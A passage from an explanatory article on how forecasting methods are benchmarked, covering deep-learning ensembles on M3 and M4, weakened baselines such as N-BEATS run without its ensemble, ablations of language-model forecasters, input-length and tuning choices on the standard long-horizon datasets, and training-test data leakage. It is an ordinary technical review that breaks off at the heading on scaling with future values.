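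Machine-learning researchers reasonably replied that each network had learned from only one short series. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares argued in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting: Size Matters* (2019) that the 2018 result holds only for extremely small samples. Their learning curves suggested that machine-learning methods improve relative to classical ones as a series gets longer.

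Makridakis and colleagues had already noted that M3's business series were short and that longer ones might let the networks train better. Their study is still good evidence about the habit of publishing neural methods for short business series without checking them against Theta or exponential smoothing, which they set out to test.

### The re-run with deep learning

Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, answered the objection by training deep networks on all the series at once. They used GluonTS, a forecasting toolkit from Amazon, and four of its models:

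- DeepAR, a recurrent network
- a deep multilayer perceptron
- a transformer, the type of network behind most language models
- WaveNet, which DeepMind first built to generate speech

They trained 50 networks of each type from different random starting weights and took the median forecast for each type, then the median over all 200 networks. Their main classical baseline was a much smaller ensemble, the median of an ARIMA forecast and an exponential-smoothing forecast.

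This time deep learning won. On all 3,003 M3 series, the 200 networks together had an sMAPE of 12.27, against 13.04 for the two-model classical ensemble. The team then tested again with a second start date, and the gap was slightly larger, at 12.60 against 13.50. The result went against the team's own 2018 finding, and both inventors of Theta were among the authors, which makes it more believable. (Amazon did pay for the computing.)

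The size of the gain still depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline on all 3,003 series | sMAPE | 200-network ensemble's error below it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive 2 | 15.46 | 20.6% |
| ARIMA | 13.94 | 12.0% |
| Exponential smoothing | 13.34 | 8.0% |
| Theta | 13.05 | 6.0% |
| ARIMA and exponential smoothing, median | 13.04 | 5.9% |
| Optimised Theta (2016) | 12.90 | 4.9% |
| Hybrid of smoothing and a Theta variant (2019) | 12.71 | 3.5% |

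The last two rows show classical methods that other papers had already tested on M3. Using them as baselines reduces the gain from about 6% to between 3.5% and 5%. The inventors of these methods could see M3's test data, but so could the people who built the deep networks. A gain remains, but a fair estimate of it is about 4% or 5%, much less than 21%.

Much of the accuracy came from combining networks. The four types of network scored between 12.71 (DeepAR) and 13.96 (WaveNet), and three of them were less accurate than Theta. Each of these scores already comes from taking the median of 50 networks, though people sometimes quote them as the scores of single networks. A single network would probably have done worse, since accuracy rose steeply as the team added the first networks to an ensemble and then levelled off at about 75 networks.

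The deep ensemble also mixed four types of model against the classical ensemble's two, which could make the comparison unfair, so the team tested the deep types in pairs. All six pairs beat the classical pair, by between 0.4% and 6.1%, and the pairs that included DeepAR did best. So the deep ensemble's advantage doesn't come only from mixing more types of model, although every deep pair still contained 100 networks and the classical pair contained only two models.

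#### Fitting both sides to the same objective

On the 1,045 long monthly series, the deep ensemble was 8.1% worse than the classical one at forecasting the next month and 8.4% better at forecasting the eighteenth. The team suspected that this was due to the training objective, not the type of model. ARIMA and exponential smoothing are normally fitted to minimise the error one month ahead, whereas the deep networks were trained on the errors of all 18 months together.

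One experiment compared two versions of Holt's method. The first chose its smoothing settings in the usual way, to minimise the error one month ahead, and the second chose them to minimise the average error over 18 months. The second was worse at short range and better at long range, the same pattern as the deep networks. So a method from the 1950s can gain part of deep learning's apparent advantage at long horizons by optimising for a different objective. The experiment covered only Holt's method. The ARIMA and exponential-smoothing baselines in the table kept the one-month objective, so the 5.9% probably overstates the networks' advantage, though these results don't show by how much.

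#### Giving both sides the same data

The team also trained a linear regression on many series at once, as a baseline to separate the effect of cross-learning from that of deep networks. Its sMAPE was 16.99, worse than Naive 2's, though it came close to the classical ensemble on yearly series. If this is a fair control, cross-learning is useful on mixed data like M3's only with a flexible model.

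The regression may be too weak a control, however. For monthly data, it used only the previous 18 months as input, and it made longer forecasts by feeding its own forecasts back in. The networks could also use each series' start date, its field (finance or industry, for example) and an identifying number.

#### The cost of the gain

Tuning the four deep models took 7,289 hours, or about 304 days of machine time. Training them and forecasting the 1,045 series took another 20,680 minutes, just over two weeks, compared with 78 minutes for the classical ensemble. Tuning time depends on how many settings a team tries, and about 75 networks would have given similar accuracy with around a third of the training computation. But for a firm that must update its forecasts every week, a 5% gain may not justify days of computing.

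#### Checking that a baseline deserves its name

A baseline's score can differ between studies even when the data are the same. On the same 1,045 series, ARIMA had an sMAPE of 11.28 in the 2018 study and 11.98 in the 2022 study, about 6% worse, although the same research group ran both. A new network with an sMAPE of 11.6 would have lost to ARIMA in the first study and beaten it in the second.

A name like "ARIMA" covers many choices about software, data preparation and settings, so a reader who sees only the name in a table can't tell which version the new method beat. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), which scores 24 forecasting methods on data from an online marketplace, addresses this by using the method that business software has included for decades instead of a newly written version. The researchers regard re-coded methods that differ subtly from the original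 as the most common source of benchmark error. An easier precaution is to run the baseline on M3 or M4 first and check whether it reproduces its known score.

### Taking the ensemble out of a baseline

The runner-up in M5 used a deep network, N-BEATS, to adjust its forecasts. In *N-BEATS*, Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019) set out to show that a pure neural network, without exponential smoothing, could beat the winner of M4.

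The network consists of a long chain of blocks. Each block receives a window of recent values and produces two things, a partial forecast and a "backcast", which is its attempt to reproduce the window it has just seen. The program subtracts the backcast from the window and hands the remainder to the next block, so later blocks work on what earlier ones failed to explain. If $x_\ell$ is the window that block $\ell$ receives, $\hat{x}_\ell$ its backcast and $\hat{y}_\ell$ its partial forecast, then

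$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1}-\hat{x}_{\ell-1},\qquad \hat{y}=\sum_\ell \hat{y}_\ell$$

The final forecast $\hat{y}$ is the sum of all the partial ones.

On the M4 data, N-BEATS had an OWA of 0.795, about 3% better than the 0.821 of Smyl's hybrid, which had won the competition. However, the test data was public by the time N-BEATS was evaluated. The best purely statistical entry in the competition had scored 0.861.

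That score belongs to an ensemble of 180 networks. Oreshkin and colleagues trained networks on three error measures and six input window lengths, with several random starts for each combination, and took the median forecast. They explain that all the top M4 entries were ensembles and that they used one "to be comparable". Standard techniques for preventing overfitting improved the individual networks but made the ensemble worse, so they left those techniques out. A single N-BEATS network is therefore weaker than its designers could have made it.

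Later papers often compare their models with N-BEATS after removing the ensemble. Codesota, a website that collects published benchmark scores, has such an entry, marked "no ensemble", from the comparison table in the paper on TimeMixer++, a newer neural forecaster. Its sMAPE is 11.851, while Oreshkin and colleagues reported 11.135, so the error is 6% higher. Its OWA is 0.85. (Codesota labels these error measures "higher is better" and so ranks the worst model first, which is a reason to use it only as an index.)

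*Time-LLM* (2023), which introduces a forecaster built on a large language model, reports an OWA of 0.896 for N-BEATS, worse than that of the best statistical entry in M4.

The same thing has happened to other models. The table draws on the comparison tables in *Time-LLM* and in three more papers that each introduce a neural forecaster: *TimeMixer* (2024), *TVNet* (2025) and *iTFKAN* (2025). TimesNet, a neural network from 2022, is a baseline in many later papers.

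| Method | Best OWA reported on M4 | Worse figures for the same method elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS, 180 networks | 0.795 | 0.85 and 0.896 |
| Smyl's hybrid, the 2018 winner | 0.821 | – |
| TimeMixer++ | 0.821 | – |
| TVNet | 0.832 | – |
| TimeMixer | 0.840 | 0.87 in *iTFKAN* |
| iTFKAN | 0.85 | – |
| TimesNet | 0.851 | 0.88 in *iTFKAN*, 0.955 in *Time-LLM* |
| Time-LLM | 0.859 | – |
| Best statistical entry in 2018 | 0.861 | – |

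Of the newer models in the table, only the full N-BEATS ensemble beat the 2018 winner. TimeMixer++ matched the winner's score about six years later.

Time-LLM shows how much the score reported for a baseline can change a result. Its OWA of 0.859 is 10% better than the 0.955 it reports for TimesNet, but 1% worse than the 0.851 that *TVNet* reports for TimesNet. Time-LLM is also practically level with the best statistical entry from 2018, but the paper's M4 table doesn't show this because it lists only other neural and linear models. The M4 tables in *TVNet* and *iTFKAN* also omit Theta, Comb and the 2018 winner.

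Weak baselines can also spread from one paper to the next. *Time-LLM* and *TVNet* report the same results for the linear model DLinear on M4, with a sMAPE of 16.965 on the yearly series and an overall OWA of 1.051, which is worse than Naive 2. The exact match suggests that one set of researchers copied the numbers or reran the same code with the same settings. *iTFKAN* reports an OWA of 0.90 for the same model. Copying results is common and saves a lot of computing, but it means one badly run baseline can make the new methods in many later papers look good.

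Researchers who propose a new network design have a decent argument for removing the ensemble from N-BEATS. They want to know whether their design is better, and an average of 180 networks hides that. Comparing single networks also compares like with like. The problem is that people remove the ensemble without restoring the techniques that the designers of N-BEATS dropped because they were using one. Beating a single N-BEATS network also supports only the claim that one design is better than another. It doesn't support a claim to the most accurate forecasts on M4, since anyone who wants accurate forecasts can run the ensemble.

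Removing the ensemble from N-BEATS raises its OWA by about 0.055, while single-network N-BEATS and TimeMixer differ by only about 0.01. A researcher could therefore easily mistake the effect of an ensemble for the effect of a new idea.

A new ensemble should be compared with another ensemble, but that leaves open which kind. In *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025) tested 33 ways of combining forecasts on 50 real datasets. They found that stacking, in which a second model learns how to combine the forecasts of other models, consistently improved accuracy. They also note that forecasters still treat simple linear combinations as the state of the art. If they are right, a new ensemble should have to beat at least a plain average.

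### Baselines for pretrained and language-model forecasters

The same faults turned up when companies and universities began to publish pretrained forecasting models, which forecast new series without retraining. Christoph Bergmeir, a co-author of the guide to evaluation pitfalls by Hewamalage and colleagues, criticised this literature in *LLMs and Foundational Models* (2024). Hyndman summarises the critique in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), his answer to a journalist's questions. Bergmeir checked the published results and found the models often performed nowhere near as well as the papers claimed. Many papers implemented the classical benchmarks badly, chose them selectively or left them out. Hyndman calls poor baselines the biggest problem Bergmeir identified, and says papers routinely beat "under-tuned or de-ensembled versions of classical methods" and then claim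 victory.

Papers on new deep networks weaken the N-BEATS baseline by leaving out its ensemble, and papers on pretrained models do the same to ARIMA and exponential smoothing. Hyndman suggests asking exactly which statistical benchmarks the researchers used, how they tuned them, and whether the benchmarks had the advantages, such as ensembling, that made them strong in the original studies.

Other researchers have reached the same view. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* lists suboptimal statistical models and very small test sets among the reasons why current tests of pretrained forecasters fall short. The criticism does not come only from the classical side of the field, where Hyndman might be suspected of defending his own methods. Bergmeir has published on forecasting with recurrent neural networks, and the M4 scores above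 show the same fault among neural forecasters, where no classical method is at stake.

Hyndman thinks pretrained models have changed how organisations produce forecasts, since one model can replace thousands of separately tuned ones and a team without a statistician can use it. But he doubts that they have made forecasts more accurate in general. Bergmeir's critique dates from 2024, so newer models need their own tests.

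#### Removing the part that gets the credit

When a method is promoted for one component, the most informative baseline is often the same method without that component, a comparison called an ablation. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran ablations on three popular forecasters built around large language models, including Time-LLM.

These forecasting models convert a series of numbers into input a language model accepts, pass it through that model, and turn the output back into a forecast. Their developers hope that a model trained on huge amounts of text has learned general skills for handling sequences. Tan and colleagues removed the language model, or replaced it with a single basic attention layer (a component that lets a network weigh parts of its input against one another), and left the rest unchanged.

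The forecasts didn't get worse, and in most cases they got better. Tan and colleagues also found that pretrained language models did no better than the same models trained from scratch on the forecasting data, so the knowledge gained from text wasn't helping. It didn't help even when there were few examples to train on, where you would most expect prior knowledge to matter.

The language model required by far the most computation of any part of these systems and was the reason they were published. Whatever accuracy they had came from other parts, probably the layers that cut a series into short pieces and process them, since Tan and colleagues found that simple models with just these layers performed about as well. Comparing the systems with other published forecasters, however strong, could not have revealed this, because such a comparison measures only the accuracy of the whole system.

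The result applies to forecasts made from numbers alone. Language models may still be useful to a forecaster who also has text, such as news of a strike or a planned promotion, which ARIMA and Theta cannot use. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes this limitation of classical methods but still recommends them for numerical forecasts as strong baselines that take little compute. Bergmeir argued similarly in a 2024 talk, *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models*, that the way forward is to give models several kinds of information instead of ever more time series. A fair test of that idea would need a baseline that uses the same news, such as a Theta forecast adjusted by a person who has read the news.

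## Equalising tuning, input length and choice of datasets

Even a strong baseline can lose unfairly if researchers tune it less than the new method, give it less history, or test it only on data that suit the new method. All three problems occur in long-horizon forecasting, where most deep-learning papers since 2021 have used the same nine datasets. Researchers declared successive Transformers the best on these datasets until a single-layer model beat them in 2022.

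### The nine datasets

| Dataset | What it records | Series | Time steps | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Load and oil temperature of electricity transformers | 7 each | 17,420 | 1 hour |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same, measured more often | 7 each | 69,680 | 15 minutes |
| Electricity | Power use of 321 customers | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour |
| Traffic | How full San Francisco's freeways are | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour |
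| Weather | Temperature, humidity and so on in Germany | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes |
| Exchange-Rate | Currencies of eight countries | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day |
| ILI | Flu-like illness in the United States | 7 | 966 | 1 week |

(ETT is short for electricity transformer temperature. These transformers are equipment in a power grid and have nothing to do with Transformer networks.)

*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) traces the usual test procedure to Informer, a Transformer from 2021. Researchers forecast 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead and report the error at each horizon. For the weekly illness data, the horizons are 24 to 60 weeks. A horizon of 720 steps covers five days for Weather, 30 days for Traffic and about two years for exchange rates.

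The main error measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared forecast errors. Researchers usually rescale each series first, so a forecast that always gave the series' average would score roughly 1. New methods often differ by tiny amounts on this scale. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto give a typical results table where three methods from 2025 score 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on ETTm1 when forecasting 96 steps ahead. They ask what has really improved when a model lowers the MSE by 0.003.

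### A model with one layer

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested the Transformers against about the simplest model that could do the job. If $X_i$ holds the last $L$ values of series $i$, and $\hat{X}_i$ holds the forecasts for the next $T$ values, then

$$\hat{X}_i = W X_i$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with $T$ rows and $L$ columns, so each forecast is a weighted sum of past values. With 336 past hours and 96 future hours, the model has 96 × 336 = 32,256 weights, and it uses the same weights for every series in the dataset. For example, if the row for noon tomorrow has weights of 0.5 on today's noon value, 0.5 on the noon value six days earlier and zero elsewhere, the forecast is the average of the values one day and one week before noon tomorrow.

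Zeng and colleagues also tried two variants. NLinear subtracts the last known value from the input and adds it back to the forecast, which helps when the level of a series shifts. DLinear splits the input into a moving average and a remainder and applies a separate layer to each. With 96 inputs and a horizon of 720, DLinear has about 140,000 weights, compared with 20.7 million for FEDformer, a Transformer from 2022.

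FEDformer was usually the best of the five Transformers in the comparison. NLinear had a lower MSE than FEDformer in all 36 tests (nine datasets at four horizons), by 0.5% to 48%. On exchange rates, even repeating the last known value beat all five Transformers, with an error 45% below FEDformer's at 96 days and 31% below at 720 days.

One narrow test gave no sign that a shortage of training data was holding the Transformers back. Zeng and colleagues retrained FEDformer on a single year of the Traffic dataset instead of the full training set, and its error fell slightly at all four horizons.

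### Direct forecasts and longer inputs

Zeng and colleagues suspected that the Transformers had looked good partly because of how the older baselines made long forecasts. Those baselines forecast one step at a time from their own predictions, hundreds of times over, so small errors build up. If a series stays at 100 and a model forecasts each value 1% above the one before, its forecast reaches 260 after 96 steps. A direct method predicts all 96 steps at once and trains on the error at every step, so training would quickly correct such a drift.

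Both the Transformers and the linear models mostly used direct forecasts. The linear models' success fits the suspicion, although a clean test would run the same model with both direct and step-by-step forecasting. Step-by-step forecasting is not always worse, since it worked best for the neural network in the 2018 study of M3 data. *ReNF*, a 2026 paper on long-horizon forecasters, combines the two approaches.

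Input length mattered even more. Zeng and colleagues gave their linear models 336 past values and the Transformers 96. For hourly data, 96 values cover four days, so the input for a forecast made on a Friday evening includes no weekend, whereas 336 values include two. They chose different lengths because, when they tested twelve input lengths from 24 to 720, the linear models improved a lot with longer inputs while the Transformers stayed level or got worse.

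Later results show the effect of this choice. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025) ran DLinear with only 96 inputs. The table compares their scores with those of Zeng and colleagues for forecasts 96 steps ahead.

| Dataset | FEDformer, 96 inputs | DLinear, 336 inputs | DLinear, 96 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
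| Electricity | 0.193 | 0.140 | 0.195 |
| Traffic | 0.587 | 0.410 | 0.648 |
| Weather | 0.217 | 0.176 | 0.196 |

With inputs of equal length, DLinear is 1% worse than FEDformer on Electricity, 10% worse on Traffic and 10% better on Weather. The scores come from two teams, so small gaps mean little, but in Zeng and colleagues' own paper, their plain linear model was also 2% to 6% worse than FEDformer on ETTh1 with an input length of 96.

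The linear models won mainly because they could use a longer history and the Transformers of 2022 could not. That is a real advantage, and a forecaster with two weeks of data should use it. But a researcher who fixed the input length at 96 time steps could have honestly reported the opposite result for Traffic.

### The shuffle test

Attention, the main component of a Transformer, does not account for order by itself, so designers have to add information about each value's position. To check whether this worked, Zeng and colleagues shuffled the input values at random before forecasting. A model that uses their order should then do much worse. The table gives the average rise in error over the four horizons.

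| Model | Exchange-Rate | ETTh1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27% | 81% |
| FEDformer | 0% | 73% |
| Autoformer | 0% | 57% |
| Informer | 0% | 2% |

On exchange rates, the last observed value is close to the best available forecast. Shuffling the input moved this value but did not make the Transformers' forecasts worse, so they can't have been relying on it. This is probably why repeating the last value gave better forecasts than the Transformers did.

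The ETTh1 results count less against the Transformers. FEDformer and Autoformer clearly depended on the order of the input. Informer didn't, but its error at 96 steps was 0.974 before shuffling, about what a constant forecast would score, so shuffling could hardly make it worse. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the Transformers of the time preserve order poorly. Their table supports this for Informer, and for all three Transformers on exchange rates, but not for FEDformer and Autoformer on data with a clear daily pattern.

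### PatchTST's reply

PatchTST, a Transformer that Nie and colleagues published in 2023, addressed much of this criticism. It cuts each series into short pieces, for instance 16 steps long, and applies attention to the pieces instead of to single values. Each piece preserves the order of its values. Like Zeng's linear models, PatchTST forecasts each series from its own past alone, with weights shared across series. Nie and colleagues gave it input lengths of 336 or 512 steps and tuned the input length of the models they compared it with.

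Moretti and colleagues compared PatchTST with linear models, giving every model the same calendar information and, on three of the four datasets, 336 inputs. When forecasting 96 steps ahead, PatchTST had an MSE of 0.345 on Traffic, 15% below the best linear model's 0.407. Its MSE was 7% lower on Electricity and 11% lower on Solar, a dataset of solar-power output. On Weather, a linear model with separate weights for each series had an MSE of 0.144, against PatchTST's 0.148. The Weather series are measurements of 21 different quantities, such as temperature and rainfall, so a single set of weights shared across them fits poorly.

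The 2022 result therefore applies to the Transformers of that time, not to Transformers in general. PatchTST does outperform a well-run linear model, but by much less than it outperforms a linear model restricted to 96 inputs.

### What happens when every model can choose its input length

Many researchers then went back to giving every model 96 time steps of input, a convention that iTransformer, another Transformer, made popular. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues argue in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025) that using the same input length for every model is unfair, because models differ in how much history they can use.

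In one comparison, each model's input length was selected from five options between 96 and 720, using validation data (data reserved for choosing settings). For models that treat each series separately, such as PatchTST and DLinear, 96 was selected only 11% of the time. For models that combine information across series, 96 or 192 was selected in 55% of cases. A fixed input length of 96 therefore handicaps PatchTST and DLinear more than their newer rivals. On the Weather dataset, Crossformer clearly beats TimeMixer with an input length of 96 but loses to it with 336.

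After this tuning, PatchTST had the best average rank, 2.14, among ten model variants on seven datasets. DLinear averaged 5.43, level with several newer models. Abdelmalak and colleagues also describe a paper that tried inputs of 480, 1,920 and 3,600 steps for its own method but left every baseline at 96.

### Differences that results tables leave out

Input length is at least easy to look up. Moretti and colleagues took design choices that papers often treat as details and measured how much each one matters when the rest of the model stays the same. The table shows some of their results for forecasts 96 steps ahead.

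| Model and dataset | What they added or changed | MSE without it | MSE with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer, Electricity | Some weights specific to each series | 0.180 | 0.151 |
| Plain Transformer, Traffic | Some weights specific to each series | 0.392 | 0.417 |
| PatchTST, Traffic | Calendar information | 0.383 | 0.355 |
| Basic neural network, Electricity | PatchTST in its place | 0.129 | 0.125 |
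| Basic neural network, Traffic | PatchTST in its place | 0.376 | 0.345 |

On the Electricity dataset, switching from a basic neural network to PatchTST lowered the error by 3%, while using separate weights for each series lowered TimeMixer's error by 16%. Those weights were found only by reading TimeMixer's code. A paper that compared TimeMixer with a model without such weights could easily credit the gain to TimeMixer's main idea of processing the data at several time scales.

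Differences in calendar information also make comparisons unfair. The original iTransformer uses it and the original PatchTST and DLinear do not, yet researchers often put published scores for all three in one table. Moretti and colleagues also replaced iTransformer's best-known part, attention across series, with a simple network. The error barely changed on three datasets and fell by 7% on the fourth.

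Moretti and colleagues discuss a sensible objection that whole-model contests such as the M competitions have driven progress without explaining why a method wins. Such contests are enough for a company that just wants accurate forecasts. But most of the deep learning papers claim that a particular new component improves forecasting, and testing that claim requires the other parts of the models to match. Moretti and colleagues propose a short form for each model that lists its input length, the outside information it uses and which weights the series share.

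### Small changes that reorder the ranking

In *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) re-tuned eight leading models on a larger scale, training about 5,000 networks across 14 datasets. They conclude that slight changes to the setup or the error measure undermine the belief that newly published models are advancing the field.

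The 2025 preprint *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* covers five of the models and more than 3,500 networks. In the papers that introduced them, three of the five had the lowest MSE in most tests: PatchTST in 87.5%, TimeMixer in 81% to 94% depending on the tuning, and TimeXer in 85.7%. Brigato and colleagues tried up to 40 combinations of settings for each model on each task, including input lengths from 96 to 512, and then averaged three training runs.

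PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer each had an average MSE rank of 2.93 across the datasets, compared with 3.00 for TimeMixer and 3.21 for DLinear. Five equally good models would each average 3. None of the models is generally best, although they perform differently on some datasets.

Brigato and colleagues then simulated a slightly smaller study by taking six common datasets and leaving out one horizon at a time. The table gives the average MSE for four of the models.

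| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.437 | TimeXer |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.418 | TimeXer |
| 336 | 0.335 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 | DLinear |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.318 | iTransformer |

Most of these gaps are tiny, and leaving out the 336-step result is enough to move DLinear from last place to first. The four averages imply that its error was about 0.68 at 336 steps and only 0.47 at 720. Errors normally grow with the horizon, so something went badly wrong at 336, perhaps on a single dataset.

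A single dataset can matter as much. Across all 14 datasets, iTransformer's average MSE was 20% below that of TimeXer, the next best model. The lead drops below 1% without MotorImagery, a health dataset on which iTransformer's error was less than half of any other model's. Datasets with large errors have more weight in an average of MSE, and the errors on MotorImagery were several times larger than on most of the others.

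Merging datasets can also change the count of wins. The paper that introduced iTransformer reported that the model had the lowest MSE in 33.3% of individual tests. In the same paper, averaging over the horizons and counting the four ETT datasets as one raised the share to 71.4%. There is a case for merging the ETT datasets, since they are so similar.

### Choosing the datasets

Roque and colleagues found in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) that a researcher free to pick any four datasets could make any one of 46% of the tested methods look like the best.

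A made-up example shows how this works. Four methods have these errors on five datasets:

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.8 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 11.0 |
| C | 13 | 13 | 9 | 8 | 13 | 11.2 |
| D | 13 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12.2 |

Method A is the best overall. A researcher who uses only two of the five datasets can choose from ten pairs, and A wins on eight of them. But B wins on the pair of datasets 1 and 2, by 15% over A, and C wins by the same margin on datasets 3 and 4. So three of the four methods can look best, although B's average error is 12% higher than A's and C's is 14% higher. D is never the best on any dataset and can't win on any pair. With nine datasets and room for four, a researcher can choose from 126 combinations.

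This can happen without cheating. The inventor of B may have designed it for data like datasets 1 and 2 and so tested it there. Another researcher may drop a dataset because the program ran out of memory on it. Roque's 46% is the share of methods that could look best if someone picked the datasets on purpose. It doesn't measure how often researchers do this, but it does show that a win on four datasets is weak evidence when the winner's inventor chose them.

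### Do these datasets mainly reward learning a cycle?

Testing on all nine datasets prevents cherry-picking, but Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeking SOTA* that the nine are too alike. Power use, traffic and weather follow daily cycles that look much the same in the training and test data, so a model that learns the cycle has learned most of what there is to learn. As evidence, the researchers point to SparseTSF, a forecaster with fewer than 1,000 weights that competes with far larger networks.

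They also tested plain autoregression, the part of ARIMA that uses only recent values, which dates from the 1950s. On the four ETT datasets it matched or beat most of the deep networks. But they copied the networks' scores from several papers with different setups, and their PatchTST scores are far worse than those Abdelmalak and colleagues got after tuning. This is the same weak-baseline problem, but here it favours the classical method. The table uses the tuned scores instead, and all its scores are averaged over the four horizons.

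| Dataset | Autoregression | PatchTST, as Saqur and colleagues list it | PatchTST, tuned by Abdelmalak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.396 | 0.507 | 0.422 |
| ETTh2 | 0.340 | 0.391 | 0.365 |
| ETTm1 | 0.357 | 0.402 | 0.356 |
| ETTm2 | 0.255 | 0.290 | 0.258 |

Against the tuned PatchTST, autoregression's lead on ETTh1 shrinks from 22% to 6%, and the two are practically tied on the ETTm datasets. PatchTST is still not clearly better than autoregression on any of the four ETT datasets, so the argument holds there under a fairer comparison.

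Zeng and colleagues found similar evidence when they gave FEDformer an older stretch of data, ending 96 hours earlier, and had it forecast the same 720 hours. Its error rose by only 6% on Electricity and 2% on Traffic. Losing the four most recent days of data made little difference, which suggests that the model is mostly repeating a stable pattern.

If the argument is right, the ranking should also change on data without a fixed cycle. Abdelmalak and colleagues tested this on six simulated chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum. DLinear came last on five of them, with errors 45% to 118% above Crossformer's. Crossformer had the best average rank on the chaotic systems, though it had the worst on the seven standard datasets. The series in the simulated systems also strongly influence one another, but this can't fully explain DLinear's poor results, because a version of Crossformer that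 processes each series separately still came second.

The argument fits some of the nine datasets worse than others. Exchange rates have no strong cycle, and simple forecasts do well on them because there is so little to predict. Traffic has strong daily and weekly cycles, yet PatchTST beats linear models on it by 15%, so the data must contain patterns that a weighted sum can't capture. Saqur and colleagues ran their autoregression test only on ETT. Their paper reprints the reviews from a conference that rejected it, including a complaint that it ignored newer and broader collections of test data such as GIFT-Eval.

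### Checks to run on a results table

A reader can do most of these checks in a few minutes, without running any code.

1. Find the input length of every method, including the baselines. DLinear's score is a handy clue. On Electricity at 96 steps, it gets about 0.140 with 336 inputs and about 0.195 with 96. If a table shows 0.195, the linear baseline saw only four days of data.
2. Look for a simple forecast among the baselines. On exchange rates, repeating the last value scores 0.081 at 96 days, and any method that does worse has learned nothing useful there. For the ETT datasets, look for autoregression.
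3. See who produced the baseline scores. If the authors copied them, the models may have had different inputs or calendar information. Saqur and colleagues re-ran SparseTSF on ETTh2 at 720 steps and got an MSE of 0.383, 25% worse than the published 0.307.
4. Check how many settings the authors tried for their own method and how many for each rival. If the rivals ran on default settings, part of the gain is probably tuning.
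5. Compare the gain with the variation between training runs. In the tests by Moretti and colleagues, the spread between runs was often below 0.002 but reached 0.009 for one Transformer on Traffic. A gain of 0.003 could be noise there.
6. Recalculate the average without the dataset on which the new method wins by most, then count the four ETT datasets as one, then leave out one horizon at a time. If the winner changes, the table doesn't support a general claim.
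7. List the standard datasets that are missing and look for a reason. A paper that reports four of the nine should explain what happened to the other five.

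## Finding leaks between training data and test data

Comparing a new method with a strong, well-tuned baseline on all nine standard datasets can still show a false gain if information about the test data reached the method before scoring. Forecasting has five main kinds of leakage, and researchers can introduce any of them by accident.

### Cutting windows before splitting the series

A network usually learns from windows, which are short stretches of a series paired with the value that comes next. With ten days of temperatures, a researcher might use days 1 to 3 to predict day 4, days 2 to 4 to predict day 5, and so on. The safe order is to set aside the test days before cutting the windows. If the researcher cuts the windows first and then splits them at random, the window that predicts day 6 can land in the test data while the window that uses days 4 to 6 to predict day 7 lands in the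 training data. The network then trains on the temperature of day 6, which it will be tested on predicting.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect on a small LSTM, the type of network in Smyl's hybrid. They used 1,462 daily temperatures from 2013 to 2017 and forecast one to three days ahead. They built a clean and a leaky version of each set-up, splitting the series before cutting it into windows in the clean version and afterwards in the leaky one. They repeated most set-ups ten times, for a total of 480 runs.

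They also compared ways of splitting the data. The simplest is to train on the first 80% of the series and test on the rest. Ten-fold cross-validation cuts the series into ten consecutive blocks and tests on each block after training on the other nine. The table gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE, here in degrees) for ten-day windows.

| Days ahead | Split | Clean | Leaky | Apparent gain from the leak |
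|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80/20 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.2% |
| 1 | Ten-fold | 1.94 | 1.86 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 80/20 | 1.75 | 1.80 | −2.5% |
| 2 | Ten-fold | 2.09 | 1.68 | 19.3% |
| 3 | 80/20 | 2.03 | 1.98 | 2.6% |
| 3 | Ten-fold | 2.89 | 2.30 | 20.5% |

A split into training, validation and test data also kept the gain below 5%. This makes sense because when the split follows time order, all the training windows end before the test period starts. In cross-validation, the training windows just after a test block use the block's last days as inputs.

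The 20% drop in error is probably not typical. A block has about 146 days, and only about the last ten can end up in a training window, which seems too few to cut the error by a fifth. At two days ahead, the standard deviation of the clean runs was 0.47, larger than the gap of 0.40. The leaky networks also forecast two days ahead more accurately than one day ahead, which is hard to believe. The result comes from one dataset and one small network. Even the clean version of ten-fold cross-validation trains on blocks that come after the test block, so it isn't a strict test of forecasting.

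Shuffling looks like a more ordinary problem. In runs of equal length that all cut the data into windows before splitting it, the error was 1.63 with a random 80/20 split and 1.78 with a split in time order. Part of that 8% difference may come from testing on different days.

### Scaling with future values

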